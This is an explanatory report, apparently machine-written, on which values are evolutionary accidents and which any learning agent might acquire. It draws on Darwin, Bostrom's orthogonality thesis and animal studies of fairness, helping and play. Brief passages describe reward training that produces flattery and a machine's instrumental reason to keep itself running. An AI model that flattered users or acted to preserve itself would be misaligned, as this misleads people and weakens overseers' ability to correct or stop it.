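# Which human values are evolutionary accidents and which any learning agent might acquire

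## What it means for a value to be an accident

People care about their children, fair treatment, staying alive and many other things. Some of these preferences may exist only because human evolution took the path it did. Others may arise in any creature or machine that has goals and has to learn. Darwin made a similar distinction in *The Descent of Man*. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would, like worker bees, "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

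Darwin thought it highly probable that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect came near the human level. Social instincts make an animal enjoy the company of its fellows and feel some sympathy with them. As its memory improves, it keeps recalling what it has done. Hunger is strong but brief, and hard to recall vividly afterwards, while the social instinct is always present, so an animal that satisfied its hunger against its social instinct looks back with dissatisfaction. Language then allows the group to express what it wants from each member, and habit strengthens obedience. On Darwin's account, these steps produce a conscience, but what the group wants, and so what the conscience requires, depends on the species' way of life.

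Darwin's contemporaries disliked this. The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe, as the Darwin Correspondence Project recounts, rebuked him for making the brutality of bees moral. Darwin answered that the bees' instincts had arisen for the good of their community. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected more subtly that a superior bee would surely aspire to a milder way of keeping numbers down. Darwin doubted it, and pointed to human societies that had limited their populations by killing infant girls. That reply doesn't defeat Sidgwick's point, because people have also argued themselves out of infanticide. If reflection leads all intelligent creatures in the same direction, their moralities might converge. The philosopher Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives a better answer than Darwin's. When we reflect, we always judge some evaluations by others,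 so a thoughtful bee would reason from a bee's premises. Bees and people might still agree, but anyone who expects them to must find a premise that both already hold.

### Values, terminal and instrumental

In this report, a value is a lasting preference that guides choice across many situations, whether or not its holder can state it, so animals can have values too. Street argues that natural selection worked mostly on unreflective tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and that these existed long before any creature could say what parents owe their young.

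This definition also covers machines, which some people will dispute. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also defines values as systematic preferences, but holds that current AI systems have only "acquired preferences". Organisms must keep repairing and feeding themselves or die, and in his view this need gives their values a force that a program's preferences lack. That difference may well be real, but it concerns where a preference comes from and how firmly it holds, and a definition should not settle those questions in advance.

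In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on making AI systems act in line with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described "values", and 82% used preferences as a stand-in. A person who picks one of two chatbot answers has expressed a preference, but that preference is evidence of a value only if the same leaning shows up in their other choices.

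People hold terminal values for their own sake and instrumental values because they help to get something else. Survival can be either. Most people want to go on living for its own sake. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that a machine indifferent to its own existence might still have a reason to keep running if its task stretches into the future, because it can do more for the task if it is around. The two motives look alike from outside until they favor different actions. If an exact copy could finish the job equally well, the instrumental reason for preserving the original would disappear, but the terminal one would remain.

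### Four things "accident" can mean

Calling a value an evolutionary accident can mean at least four things, and people slide between them.

Calling a value an accident can mean that it is a by-product, a trait that selection did not favour for itself but that came along with one it did favour. The standard analogy comes from Gould and Lewontin's *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). A dome resting on rounded arches leaves tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, between the arches. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaicists filled these spaces with evangelists and rivers so neatly that a visitor might suppose the architect had made the spaces for the pictures. Darwin had already seen the same difficulty with social instincts. He thought it was often impossible to decide whether selection had produced an instinct or whether it was an indirect result of sympathy, reason,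 experience and imitation.

A value can be an accident in the sense that it arose through random drift. Populations are finite, so gene variants become more or less common partly by luck, especially when a few migrants found a new group. Gould and Lewontin point out that a new mutation with a selective advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* probability of establishing itself, so roughly ninety-eight of a hundred mutations that each confer a 1% advantage vanish. Harmful variants also commonly take over despite selection when population size multiplied by the strength of selection, *Ns*, is around 1 or less, as with a 1% disadvantage in a population of a hundred. Since many genes influence behaviour, selection on each one may be weak enough for this to happen. If the few animals that colonised an island happened to be unusually bold, for example, their descendants might prize risk for that reason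 alone. This example is invented because the well-worked cases of drift concern genes and bodies, though Street allows that drift perhaps helped shape human values.

A third meaning is that selection could have led to any of several stable outcomes, and history determined which one occurred. Gould and Lewontin's example is *Cerion*, a West Indian land snail. On rocky, windy coasts, its populations almost always evolve white, thick, squat shells. Whiteness and thickness can each develop by two routes and squatness by three, and all twelve combinations occur in the Bahamas. The shell is an adaptation everywhere, but the routes differ between islands because of the populations' histories, not because one route is a better design. Similarly, two human groups could have different rules for dividing a carcass, each of which works well enough once everybody expects it.

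Lastly, an "accident" can be an adaptation to conditions that only some species met. Darwin's bees are an example, since he thought the killing of drones by their sisters had served the hive. Street adds the example of lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, after which the mothers soon become receptive to mating with them. Street argues that if human ancestors had lived that way, considered human judgements about killing children would have been different too, in a loosely corresponding direction.

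These meanings differ in what would happen if history ran again. Drift would give a new result even under identical conditions, and so might a choice among stable outcomes. The bees' fratricide would probably return in any lineage that lived as bees do. By-products are harder to classify. Spandrels are unavoidable once a builder puts a dome on rounded arches, and a by-product of something every learner needs would likewise appear in every learner. "Accident" therefore has a narrower meaning here than "not selected for": a value is accidental, or contingent, if a different but equally possible history would have replaced it with another. How many values fit this definition depends on how much of history is held fixed. Killing drones is accidental if the bees' way of life is allowed to vary, but not if the hive is held fixed.

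Deciding which description fits a real value takes more than a plausible story. Gould and Lewontin describe how the biologist David Barash set a stuffed male bluebird near the nests of two pairs, once before the eggs were laid and twice after. The returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates the first time, and much less later on. Barash concluded that males guard against adultery while another male could still father the chicks. He did not test whether the males had come to recognise the dummy, which he could have done by showing it to a new male for the first time after laying. When other researchers repeated the experiment with a closely related species, no male attacked his mate, and they proposed a second adaptive story to explain both results. Claims about the origin of human values can also rest on adaptive stories accepted without testing the alternatives, and the experiments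 are much harder to run.

An accidental origin does not make a value worthless, either. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate the worry that it might with a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who learns they took the pill loses their justification for the belief, though it could still be true by luck. Some philosophers think evolution has undermined the justification for human values in the same way. Street thinks this follows only if there are truths about value that don't depend on what anyone cares about, and she rejects that assumption. Researchers can investigate where a value came from without taking a side in this debate.

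### Convergence needs a condition

A convergent value, the opposite of a contingent one, is a value that agents reach independently whenever some stated condition holds. The claim that fairness is convergent, for example, is incomplete without that condition, and nobody can check it.

Bostrom's comparison of aliens with machines shows that whether values converge depends on which kinds of mind are compared. An intelligent alien would presumably be a product of evolution, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury, predators and its offspring. If its species were social, it might also resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

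Four conditions matter most for comparing people with AI systems. The first is having any goal at all, which is the basis of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. The second is learning with finite time, memory and data, which forces an agent to choose what to attend to and what to try. The third is dealing repeatedly with other agents who can help, cheat or retaliate. The fourth is learning from human text. Human values are too mixed for any single condition to cover. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016), for example, divides them into a mammalian inheritance, human cognition and several millennia of culture.

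Unlike the other conditions, learning from human text does not lead agents to a value independently. If two language models both favor fairness because they learned it from the same books and websites, their agreement resembles common descent, in which two species share a trait inherited from a common ancestor and biologists count one origin instead of two. The condition still helps predict what such models will have in common, but human text also passes on the accidents of human history.

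### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal ("final" is his word for terminal). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine could be very skilled in this sense and use all of that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis contradicts many people's suspicion that a clever enough machine would arrive at decent values simply by being clever.

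Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The more serious objection is that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. Bostrom replies that an agent could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to understand them. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. *General purpose intelligence*, a later defence of a narrower thesis, argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals.

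The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a machine some chosen goal. He also says we can still predict a machine's goals from what competent designers intend, from a human template that the machine copies, or from the instrumental reasons that most goals share. Sarma and Hay add that intelligence and goals cannot be combined entirely freely, since an agent's goals constrain which abilities it needs. Which goals a particular training method tends to produce is a separate, empirical question.

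Heylighen goes further and holds that the thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values from text together with knowledge. This is a plausible description of what that training does, and it fits badly with Bostrom's 2012 remark that simple goals would be easier to build than human-like ones. But it does not refute the thesis, which is about what could happen, not what usually happens. Heylighen's other argument is about what is possible. He says that without values to mark what is relevant, any intelligence would have too many options to consider. If he is right, an intelligent agent needs *some* values to steer its attention, but he would need a further argument to show that they must resemble human ones.

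### How a language model is made

A language model starts as a large network of adjustable numbers that contains no knowledge. In the first stage, pretraining, it repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. To predict novels, court judgments and forum disputes well, the network has to learn how people argue, what they praise and what they are ashamed of. After pretraining, it can continue almost any text in almost any voice.

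In the next stage, the model writes two answers to the same request, and a human rater marks the better one. Developers typically use many such comparisons to build a reward function, a formula that scores new answers as the raters probably would have, and then adjust the model to produce answers that score highly. There are usually few raters. Smart and colleagues found that only 29 of their 94 papers reported how many there were, and the number tended to be under a hundred. In many papers, other language models did some or all of the rating.

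Developers then apply reinforcement learning to tasks whose results can be checked automatically, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. When an attempt passes, training makes whatever the model did along the way more likely next time, even if no person demonstrated or approved of the method.

"Human data" means the material that people supply for a model to imitate, especially pretraining text. "Optimisation pressure" means the push towards whatever scores well, whether or not any human example shows it. The two are almost indistinguishable in pretraining, where a model scores well by resembling the text. Training on human ratings combines them, because people supply the judgements but training rewards anything that earns a high rating, including flattery that no rater meant to teach. The two are most distinct on checkable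 tasks, where the score doesn't depend on how a person would have done the task. Even there, the model starts from what it learned in pretraining, so a habit that reward strengthens may have come from human writing.

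## What other species show about fairness, helping and play

Nobody can rerun evolution to see which values would reappear, but comparing people with distantly related species is a partial substitute. Those species have evolved separately from us since our lineages split, so a value we share with them may have evolved independently. It is hard to tell which shared values did and which came from a common ancestor.

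### Counting origins instead of species

Biologists take a family tree worked out from other evidence, usually DNA, and mark which species have the trait. They then look for the history that needs the fewest changes, where a change is one gain or one loss of the trait on one branch, and count the gains in that history. The tree below has two imaginary traits, A and B.

```
                            trait A   trait B
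             ┌── human        yes       yes
          ┌──┤
       ┌──┤  └── rat          yes       yes
       │  └───── dog          yes       yes
    ┌──┤
    │  │  ┌───── lizard       no        no
    │  └──┤
    │     │  ┌── crow         no        yes
    │     └──┤
 ───┤        └── crocodile    no        no
    │
    │     ┌───── octopus      no        yes
    └─────┤
          └───── clam         no        no
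```

Only the mammals (humans, rats and dogs) have trait A. If their common ancestor gained it, that takes one change, whereas if each species gained it separately, that takes three. Common descent is therefore the better explanation, and adding thousands of other mammals with the trait to the comparison would still leave only one origin.

Crows and octopuses also have trait B. If the ancestor of all eight species had it, then lizards, crocodiles and clams must each have lost it, which makes four changes: one gain and three losses. Independent origins in mammals, crows and octopuses need only three changes, so three origins is the better explanation. But the difference is only one change, and if the trait is much easier to lose than to gain, the single ancient origin may still be right. Finding more relatives without the trait would strengthen the case for three origins, but only if researchers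 have looked for the trait in those species and found it absent.

When a value has evolved independently in several lineages, that is evidence that it is convergent, because it suggests that some condition repeatedly produces it. A value that evolved only once could still be convergent if only one lineage ever met that condition. A trait that thousands of mammal species have kept, despite very different ways of life, has at least persisted when it could have been lost many times. But its persistence in mammals is weak evidence about whether an agent with no mammalian ancestor would acquire it.

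### Unequal pay

Researchers have looked for a sense of fairness in apes, monkeys, dogs, rats, parrots, crows and cleaner fish. Animals cannot explain what they think a fair share is, so the experiments test for something simpler, called inequity aversion. This is a negative reaction to the inequality of a division, beyond disappointment with one's own share.

The work began with capuchins, small South American monkeys. In *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), the primatologists Brosnan and de Waal had pairs of capuchins sit side by side and hand small stones back to an experimenter in exchange for food. When both got cucumber, they completed the exchange more than 95% of the time. When the neighbour got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the monkey still getting cucumber kept the stone or refused the food in about half the trials. Some threw the cucumber out of the cage. Refusals were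 even more common when the neighbour got the grape without handing over a stone. The published result comes from five females, because males had shown no such reaction in earlier trials.

A monkey that refuses cucumber when another gets a grape makes the inequality larger. If a grape is worth three units and a piece of cucumber one, refusing widens the gap from two to three. Economists usually reserve "inequity aversion" for a willingness to give something up to make the outcome *more* equal. Brosnan and de Waal accepted in a reply to critics that their monkeys had no way to do that. They said they were looking for an evolutionary precursor, the tendency to react when somebody else gets a better deal, not the complete human response.

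A more damaging possibility is that the monkeys refused cucumber because they could see a grape, not because they were comparing themselves with another monkey. Brosnan and de Waal tested this by putting the grape in an empty compartment, and refusals went up then too. They still argued for social comparison because refusals fell over the session when the grape was in the empty compartment but rose when another monkey was eating it. The study had only five monkeys, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

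Disappointment can also be social without involving fairness. An animal may be disappointed in a person who has better food and doesn't offer it. To test this, Jan Engelmann and colleagues had either a person or a machine deliver food to chimpanzees, with or without a partner present. The chimpanzees refused the food more often when a person delivered it, and the partner's presence made no difference.

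Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) reanalysed raw data from earlier experiments in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*. They requested the data behind 30 eligible papers and obtained 23 sets, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. In every experiment, an animal could accept or reject what it was offered while a partner either did or did not get a better deal. Their statistical model allowed responses to vary by species, study and individual. The table gives their estimates as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and 1.67 means the odds of refusal were 67% higher.

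| What raises refusals? | All species | Chimpanzees | Capuchins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner does better (against all other conditions) | 1.29 (0.97–1.72) | 0.93 (0.53–1.67) | 1.45 (0.75–2.66) |
| Better food is on show (against no better food) | 1.67 (1.11–2.60) | 1.73 (0.96–3.40) | 2.66 (0.74–10.2) |
| A partner does better (against better food merely on show) | 1.00 (0.68–1.41) | 0.92 (0.51–1.89) | 1.39 (0.86–2.29) |

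The bottom row matters most because it isolates social comparison. The estimate across all species is almost exactly 1, which indicates no effect. Studies using comparable procedures do find an effect of social comparison in people, so the method can detect one. Ritov and colleagues also repeated the analysis with only the species that earlier papers had credited with inequity aversion, and again found no effect.

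However, a lack of evidence for an effect does not show that there is no effect. The capuchin figure in the bottom row comes from 30 animals, and its interval includes a doubling of the odds. Ritov and colleagues registered only the top-row analysis in advance and call the other two exploratory. They were missing seven datasets, but only one of those had reported a positive result, so their absence probably doesn't matter much. It matters more that they deliberately excluded tasks in which animals work together, tasks in which an animal chooses between two divisions, and every experiment on dogs. They left out the dog experiments because those count how long a dog keeps working instead of recording a yes or no.

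### What the meta-analysis left out

Some of the better evidence for fairness in capuchins comes from the excluded choice tasks. Schweinfurth and Call reviewed 17 studies in *Capuchins (Sapajus apella) and their aversion to inequity*. Experiments that just handed out food never found inequity aversion, while those that used tokens were evenly split, with five finding it and five not. But when a monkey pulled a bar or drawer to decide what it and a partner would get, four of five datasets showed some preference for equality. In these tasks the monkey can bring about an equal outcome, which it can't do by refusing cucumber. In one experiment, capuchins paired with a subordinate preferred an equal division to one that favoured themselves, and the preference disappeared when a screen hid the subordinate. A later experiment reproduced the preference only when both animals had helped to obtain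 the food.

Across all tasks that required effort, Schweinfurth and Call found nine datasets in favour of inequity aversion in monkeys and six against. This count is weak evidence because the median sample was eight monkeys and results tended to vary by laboratory. Two American centres reported positive results from token exchange, while an Italian one found no effect in three different tasks. Schweinfurth and Call think the differences may be real, since monkeys with free access to food before or after testing were more likely to react to inequity. Small samples and a preference for publishing positive results could produce much the same pattern.

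Dogs react to a cruder kind of inequality. *Inequity aversion in dogs* (McGetrick and Range, 2018) reviews experiments in which two dogs took turns giving a paw on command. A dog carried on as usual if it got bread while its neighbour got sausage, but if it got nothing while its neighbour was eating, it gave up sooner than a dog working alone for nothing. It also licked its lips, yawned and scratched more, which are signs of stress. A repeat with 32 new dogs gave the same result. Wolves that had learned to press a buzzer also stopped early, so domestication is probably not the cause.

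This is harder to explain as plain disappointment, because the dog working alone also got no reward and also saw food move. But dogs quit only slightly sooner when their partner alone was rewarded than when neither dog was, and that difference was only a trend, although signs of stress differed clearly. When another researcher let dogs choose between trainers, unequal rewards didn't put them off the person responsible. They went to the trainer who had given their partner more than them, presumably because that trainer had more food.

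### Six bonobos

The most interesting positive result since the meta-analysis comes from bonobos, which are as closely related to people as chimpanzees are. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo.

In the token experiment, the subject always received carrot or apple, and its partner received either the same food or a grape. Both foods stayed in view. The bonobos refused in only 57 of 1,138 trials. When the researchers added data from an older experiment of the same design, for a total of nine bonobos and 2,027 trials, they found that the odds of handing over the token were about 3.25 times as high when both animals received the same food. The effect is large, but the experiment had no condition with an empty neighbouring room, so the sight of a hand moving a grape might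 have been enough to put the bonobos off.

The other experiment copied Engelmann's. The subject always got the worse food, from a person or a machine, with or without a partner who got the better food. Bonobos should refuse more when a person serves if they resent a stingy person, and more when a partner is present, whoever serves, if they resent inequality. They refused most when the machine served with a partner present, and far less when it served without one, which disappointment with a person cannot explain. But when a person served, the partner's presence did not raise refusals, as inequity aversion predicts it should. That result is also the opposite of the token experiment's, in which a person handed out the food and the bonobos did object.

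Radovanović and colleagues admit that they have no plausible explanation, and cautiously count the result in favour of inequity aversion. The result warrants more caution than that because the sample is so small. Each bonobo met only the person or only the machine, so the comparison is between two groups of three animals, with 45 refusals in total. The temperament of one or two bonobos could account for the difference.

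Even a firm result would not settle how many times inequity aversion evolved. Suppose bonobos, like people, have it and chimpanzees don't. The ancestor of all three species may have had it and chimpanzees lost it, or people and bonobos may each have gained it separately. Both histories take two changes (a gain and a loss, or two gains), so we couldn't tell from the family tree which one happened.

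### Does cooperation produce fairness?

Brosnan and others have proposed that inequity aversion evolves in species whose members regularly cooperate with non-relatives. An animal that can change partners benefits from noticing when its current one takes too much. The proposal implies that inequity aversion should evolve independently wherever this kind of cooperation is common, so distantly related species are the right ones to test it on.

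Parrots have large brains and complicated social lives, but most pair for life, so a bird with a greedy mate can't easily find another. *Parrots do not show inequity aversion* (Krasheninnikova, Brucks and colleagues, 2019) tested four species. Great green macaws exchanged fewer tokens when a neighbour got better food, but they exchanged about as few when the better food went to an empty compartment. African grey parrots and blue-headed macaws did not react to unequal rewards. *Kea show no evidence of inequity aversion* (Heaney, Gray and Taylor, 2017) found no reaction to a neighbour's better food in kea, New Zealand parrots that live in complex groups but aren't known to cooperate in the wild. It tested only four birds. The paper also points out a problem with the best-known positive result in birds. Crows and ravens had refused to trade when a partner did better, but they refused even more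 often when they saw the better food with no partner present.

These results are equally consistent with the cooperation hypothesis and with the simpler idea that no bird minds inequality. Only positive results in cooperative species could distinguish the two, and when Ritov and colleagues pooled the species with reported inequity aversion, all of them cooperative, they found no effect. They add that the hypothesis came from the same experiments that people now cite to support it.

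Inequity aversion has one well-established origin, somewhere in human ancestry, and possibly others in bonobos and the dog family. That is too few to tell whether it is an accident or a convergent value. Perhaps it arises when individuals depend heavily on partners they can also leave, and only humans have fully met that condition. Models of bargaining can vary this condition directly, so they are a better guide to this possibility than more monkey studies would be.

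### Rodents that help

*Exploring rodent prosociality* traces tests of helping in rodents to the 1960s, when researchers watched how animals responded to a companion receiving electric shocks. In 2011, the neuroscientist Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues introduced the modern version, in which they put a rat in an arena with a cage-mate shut inside a narrow tube that the free rat could open from outside. Of 30 rats, 23 learned to open the tube and did so regularly. Only 5 of 40 did the same when it was empty or held a toy.

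The two rats could play together afterwards, so critics suggested that the free rat just wanted company. Ben-Ami Bartal's group has since removed that reward. In *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* (2026), Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues describe a version in which the trapped rat escapes from its tube into a separate space behind a transparent, perforated divider. Over twelve daily sessions, five of eight rats regularly freed a cage-mate and four of eight freed a stranger of an unfamiliar breed, while none of eight learned to open an empty tube. Of a further 56 rats of both sexes, 31 became regular openers. The rats were further apart after the door opened, and the more often a rat had opened it, the more likely it was to open it again.

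In the original test, rats seldom freed trapped rats of an unfamiliar breed. They may have cared about the stranger's trouble and held back only because they disliked having to share the arena with that rat afterwards.

A desire for company therefore can't be the whole motive, but the free rat may still have a motive other than wanting to help. A trapped rat is probably unpleasant to be near, and the free rat may open the door to end its own discomfort. Helping would then be an instrumental value and relief the terminal one. *Distinct oxytocin signaling pathways synergistically mediate rescue-like behavior in mice* supports this possibility, reporting that mice become distressed near an anaesthetised companion and that tending to it relieves their own stress. An experiment could test this explanation by giving the free rat an easy way to leave. If it stayed and opened the door, its own comfort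 would be a poor explanation.

The trapping test provides weaker evidence of helping in mice than in rats. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint Tool* links the apparent rescues to interest in the tube itself. In *Alteration of empathy-related behaviors in two strains of mice*, normal females freed their cage-mates but most males did not, and the males took more interest in tubes that were empty or contained white chocolate. Another laboratory had found that up to 70% of males opened the tube for a cage-mate. Differences in the mice's age or sub-strain may explain the conflicting results.

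Prairie voles, North American rodents that form lasting pairs, can help a companion without any apparatus, by grooming it. Burkett and colleagues (2016), in *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents*, separated a vole from a familiar companion and either left it alone or gave it mild electric shocks. When the pair were reunited, the companion licked and groomed a shocked vole sooner and for longer than one that had only been left alone. Voles did not do this for stressed strangers. The companion's own stress hormones rose to match those of the shocked vole, so here too grooming may calm the groomer. While studying something else, Blumenthal, Kietzman and colleagues (2025) saw mice groom distressed strangers, as they report in *Stranger-directed consolation-like behavior in mice in a test of social decision making*. Researchers had tended to assume that consolation was confined to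 familiar animals.

Meadow voles, which are close relatives of prairie voles but don't form lasting pairs, showed no consolation in the 2016 experiments. If one species in a genus can have the behaviour while another lacks it, finding it in both voles and people is weak evidence that both inherited it from an early mammal. The brain systems underlying the behaviour may be older than the behaviour itself. UCLA Health, reporting on mice, describes systems that evolved for the care of offspring as a possible basis for helping other adults.

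### First aid, or an open mouth?

Early in 2025, three groups reported that mice attend to unconscious companions. In *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an escalating sequence in which a mouse sniffs and grooms its motionless partner, then bites the partner's mouth and pulls its tongue, and stops when the partner begins to move. Smithsonian magazine reports that the tongue-pulling happened in more than half of cases, and that when the researchers had put an object in the unconscious animal's mouth, it came out 80% of the time. The mice that received this attention had clearer airways and woke sooner.

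*A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals* (Sun, Wu and Hong) also reports faster recovery after intense grooming around the face and mouth. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. The researchers pinched the paws, backs and tongues of anaesthetised mice, and only the tongue pinch woke them sooner.

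There is therefore good evidence that the behaviour occurs, but the evidence about its purpose is mixed. The mice that Sun, Zhang and colleagues watched also worked on dead partners, whereas those of Cao and colleagues ignored them. The neurobiologist Peggy Mason told Scientific American that she accepts that the behaviour occurs but disagrees with what it has been called. She thinks the mice are disturbed by an unresponsive companion and are investigating it.

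Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, makes the most specific objection. In the experiments of Sun, Zhang and colleagues, the unconscious and dead mice lay on their backs, a position mice rarely adopt, while the "sleeping" mice used for comparison lay on their bellies. The belly-up posture and open mouth might be enough to trigger ordinary grooming, which would pull out the tongue and anything lodged behind it. Turning the unconscious mice over would be a simple test of this. Arakawa adds that if tongue-pulling implies a wish to rescue, then mice that eat each other, as they sometimes do, should be credited with an intent to murder.

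If Arakawa is right, selection may still have favoured the behaviour because it saves lives, but the mouse would be helping without valuing the other mouse's recovery. Although three laboratories agree about mice, their results cover only one species on the evolutionary tree.

### Helping outside the mammals

Ants evolved rescue independently. After a raid on termites, healthy workers of the African species *Megaponera analis* carry injured nestmates home, where many recover. DocCheck, a medical news site, reports that two sulphur compounds trigger the carrying and that, in mathematical models, rescue makes colonies nearly a third larger. Natural selection produced this behaviour where the rescuer and the injured belong to the same colony and share its fate. It is doubtful that the behaviour reflects a value, because picking up whatever gives off the right smell is too narrow a tendency.

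In some bird species, grown offspring stay at home and feed their parents' later broods, though these birds are helping relatives. Brucks and von Bayern (2020), in *Parrots voluntarily help each other to obtain food rewards*, gave African grey parrots tokens that only a neighbour could trade for a nut. Seven of eight parrots passed tokens through a hole to the neighbour on the first trial, with no immediate reward. They passed fewer when the neighbour had no way to trade, which suggests that they weren't simply playing with the tokens. Blue-headed macaws hardly helped in the same test.

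Neither of these parrots had minded unequal rewards in the earlier token experiments. African greys will help a neighbour get food and will also tolerate the neighbour getting better food than they do. Helping and fairness go together in human morality, but helping can evidently evolve without fairness. The last common ancestor of parrots and people lived more than 300 million years ago, and the great majority of its descendants do not help in this way, so the behaviour probably arose separately in parrots. The evidence is still limited, because it comes from one species in one laboratory.

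### Play in bees and octopuses

Play is easier to find in distantly related species than fairness or helping, but it is harder to recognise. Biologists commonly use five tests proposed by the ethologist Gordon Burghardt. The behaviour should serve no immediate purpose, be voluntary or rewarding in itself, differ from its serious version, be repeated but not rigidly or compulsively, and appear when the animal is well fed and at ease. Behaviour in many mammals and in kea parrots easily meets all five.

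Bumblebees also seem to play. In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) gave 45 bees a clear path to food, with small wooden balls on either side. The bees left the path to roll the balls, between 1 and 117 times each, although they received nothing for it. Young bees rolled more than old ones, just as young mammals play more than adults. Other bees learned that a chamber of one colour contained balls and a chamber of another colour did not. When the researchers removed the balls and let the bees choose a chamber, the bees preferred the colour they had learned to associate with balls. This result matters most because it suggests that the bees found rolling rewarding and weren't merely bumping into the balls on their way to food.

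The octopus evidence is older and thinner. Mather and Anderson (1999), in *Exploration, play, and habituation in octopuses*, put a floating pill bottle in the tanks of eight giant Pacific octopuses. Two of them repeatedly blew jets of water at it, so that it drifted across the tank and came back on the current. Kuba, Byrne and colleagues (2006), in *When do octopuses play?*, gave Lego blocks and other objects to 14 common octopuses, and nine did something playful with them, such as towing them about. An octopus finds much of its food by handling strange objects, so some of this may be misdirected foraging. A similar doubt applies to the bees, since they handle flowers to get food.

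Mammals, parrots, bees and octopuses are very distantly related. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system, so it is unlikely to have played. Play is therefore much more likely to have evolved several times than once. We don't know how many times, because hardly anyone has offered toys to beetles or snails, and most species marked on the evolutionary tree as not playing haven't been tested. If the bee and octopus results hold up, play is a stronger candidate for a convergent value than fairness is. The animals that play have different social systems (kea live in groups, octopuses mostly alone), but they all depend on learning to handle a varied world.

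## The emotional systems that mammals share

Similar behaviour in two species can come from different mechanisms. But if the same circuit produces it in both, in the same part of the brain and with the same chemicals, the two species probably inherited it from a common ancestor. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp spent nearly fifty years looking for such circuits in mammals, and in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (2011) he lists seven. He capitalises their names to show that he means brain networks, which may not match the feelings those words usually describe.

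The table gives each system's job, the main regions that Sarma and Hay list for it, and a chemical that Panksepp connects with it.

| System | What it drives | Main regions | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Exploring, foraging, pursuing goals | Ventral tegmental area, nucleus accumbens | Dopamine |
| RAGE | Attacking rivals and threats | Medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey | Substance P |
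| FEAR | Freezing, then fleeing | Central amygdala, hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey | Corticotropin-releasing factor |
| LUST | Courtship and mating | Anterior and ventromedial hypothalamus | Sex hormones |
| CARE | Nursing and protecting young | Hypothalamus | Oxytocin |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Calling for a lost companion | Periaqueductal grey, ventral septal area, anterior cingulate | Opioids, which calm it |
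| PLAY | Wrestling and chasing | Midline thalamus | Opioids |

Most of these regions lie deep in the brain, beneath the cortex, the outer layer that carries out much of our thinking. The hypothalamus also regulates hunger and hormones, and the amygdala helps detect threats. The periaqueductal grey is a column of cells in the midbrain.

### Electrodes, surgery and morphine

A weak electric current in one of these regions can make a resting animal attack, flee or call. But the current could move an animal's jaws without affecting what the animal wants, so researchers also let animals switch it on or off. As a student, Panksepp used electrodes to produce two kinds of attack in rats, a furious assault on another rat and a quiet, predatory bite at a mouse (Davis and Montag, 2019, *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*). The rats worked to turn off the current that caused the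 furious assault and to get more of the current that caused the bite. Researchers later traced the quiet bite to SEEKING.

Rats also make short, very high-pitched chirps when something good happens. Panksepp reports that rats would work to receive an electrical current anywhere in the brain that it produced these chirps. People whose doctors stimulated the periaqueductal grey reported intense feelings that faded soon after the current stopped. The seven systems were not all included for the same reason. *Personality neuroscience and psychopathology* points out that SEEKING is on the list mainly because animals will do almost anything to stimulate it, rather than because of any distinctive behaviour.

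To find out whether these behaviours need the cortex, researchers removed it from newborn rats. According to Davis and Montag, the rats grew to nearly normal weight and groomed themselves properly, and six of eight females raised their litters. When young, the operated rats were as eager to play as intact ones, but they pinned their partners less often and for less time, which Panksepp's group put down to clumsier movement and a duller sense of touch. When 16 graduate students watched an operated rat and an intact rat together for half an hour, most mistook the intact one for the rat without a cortex. Much smaller damage to one part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, cut pinning by 73% and made rats less likely to invite play.

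Newborn brains compensate well for damage, so these experiments provide less evidence about the adult cortex. They still show that a rat can want to play without a cortex.

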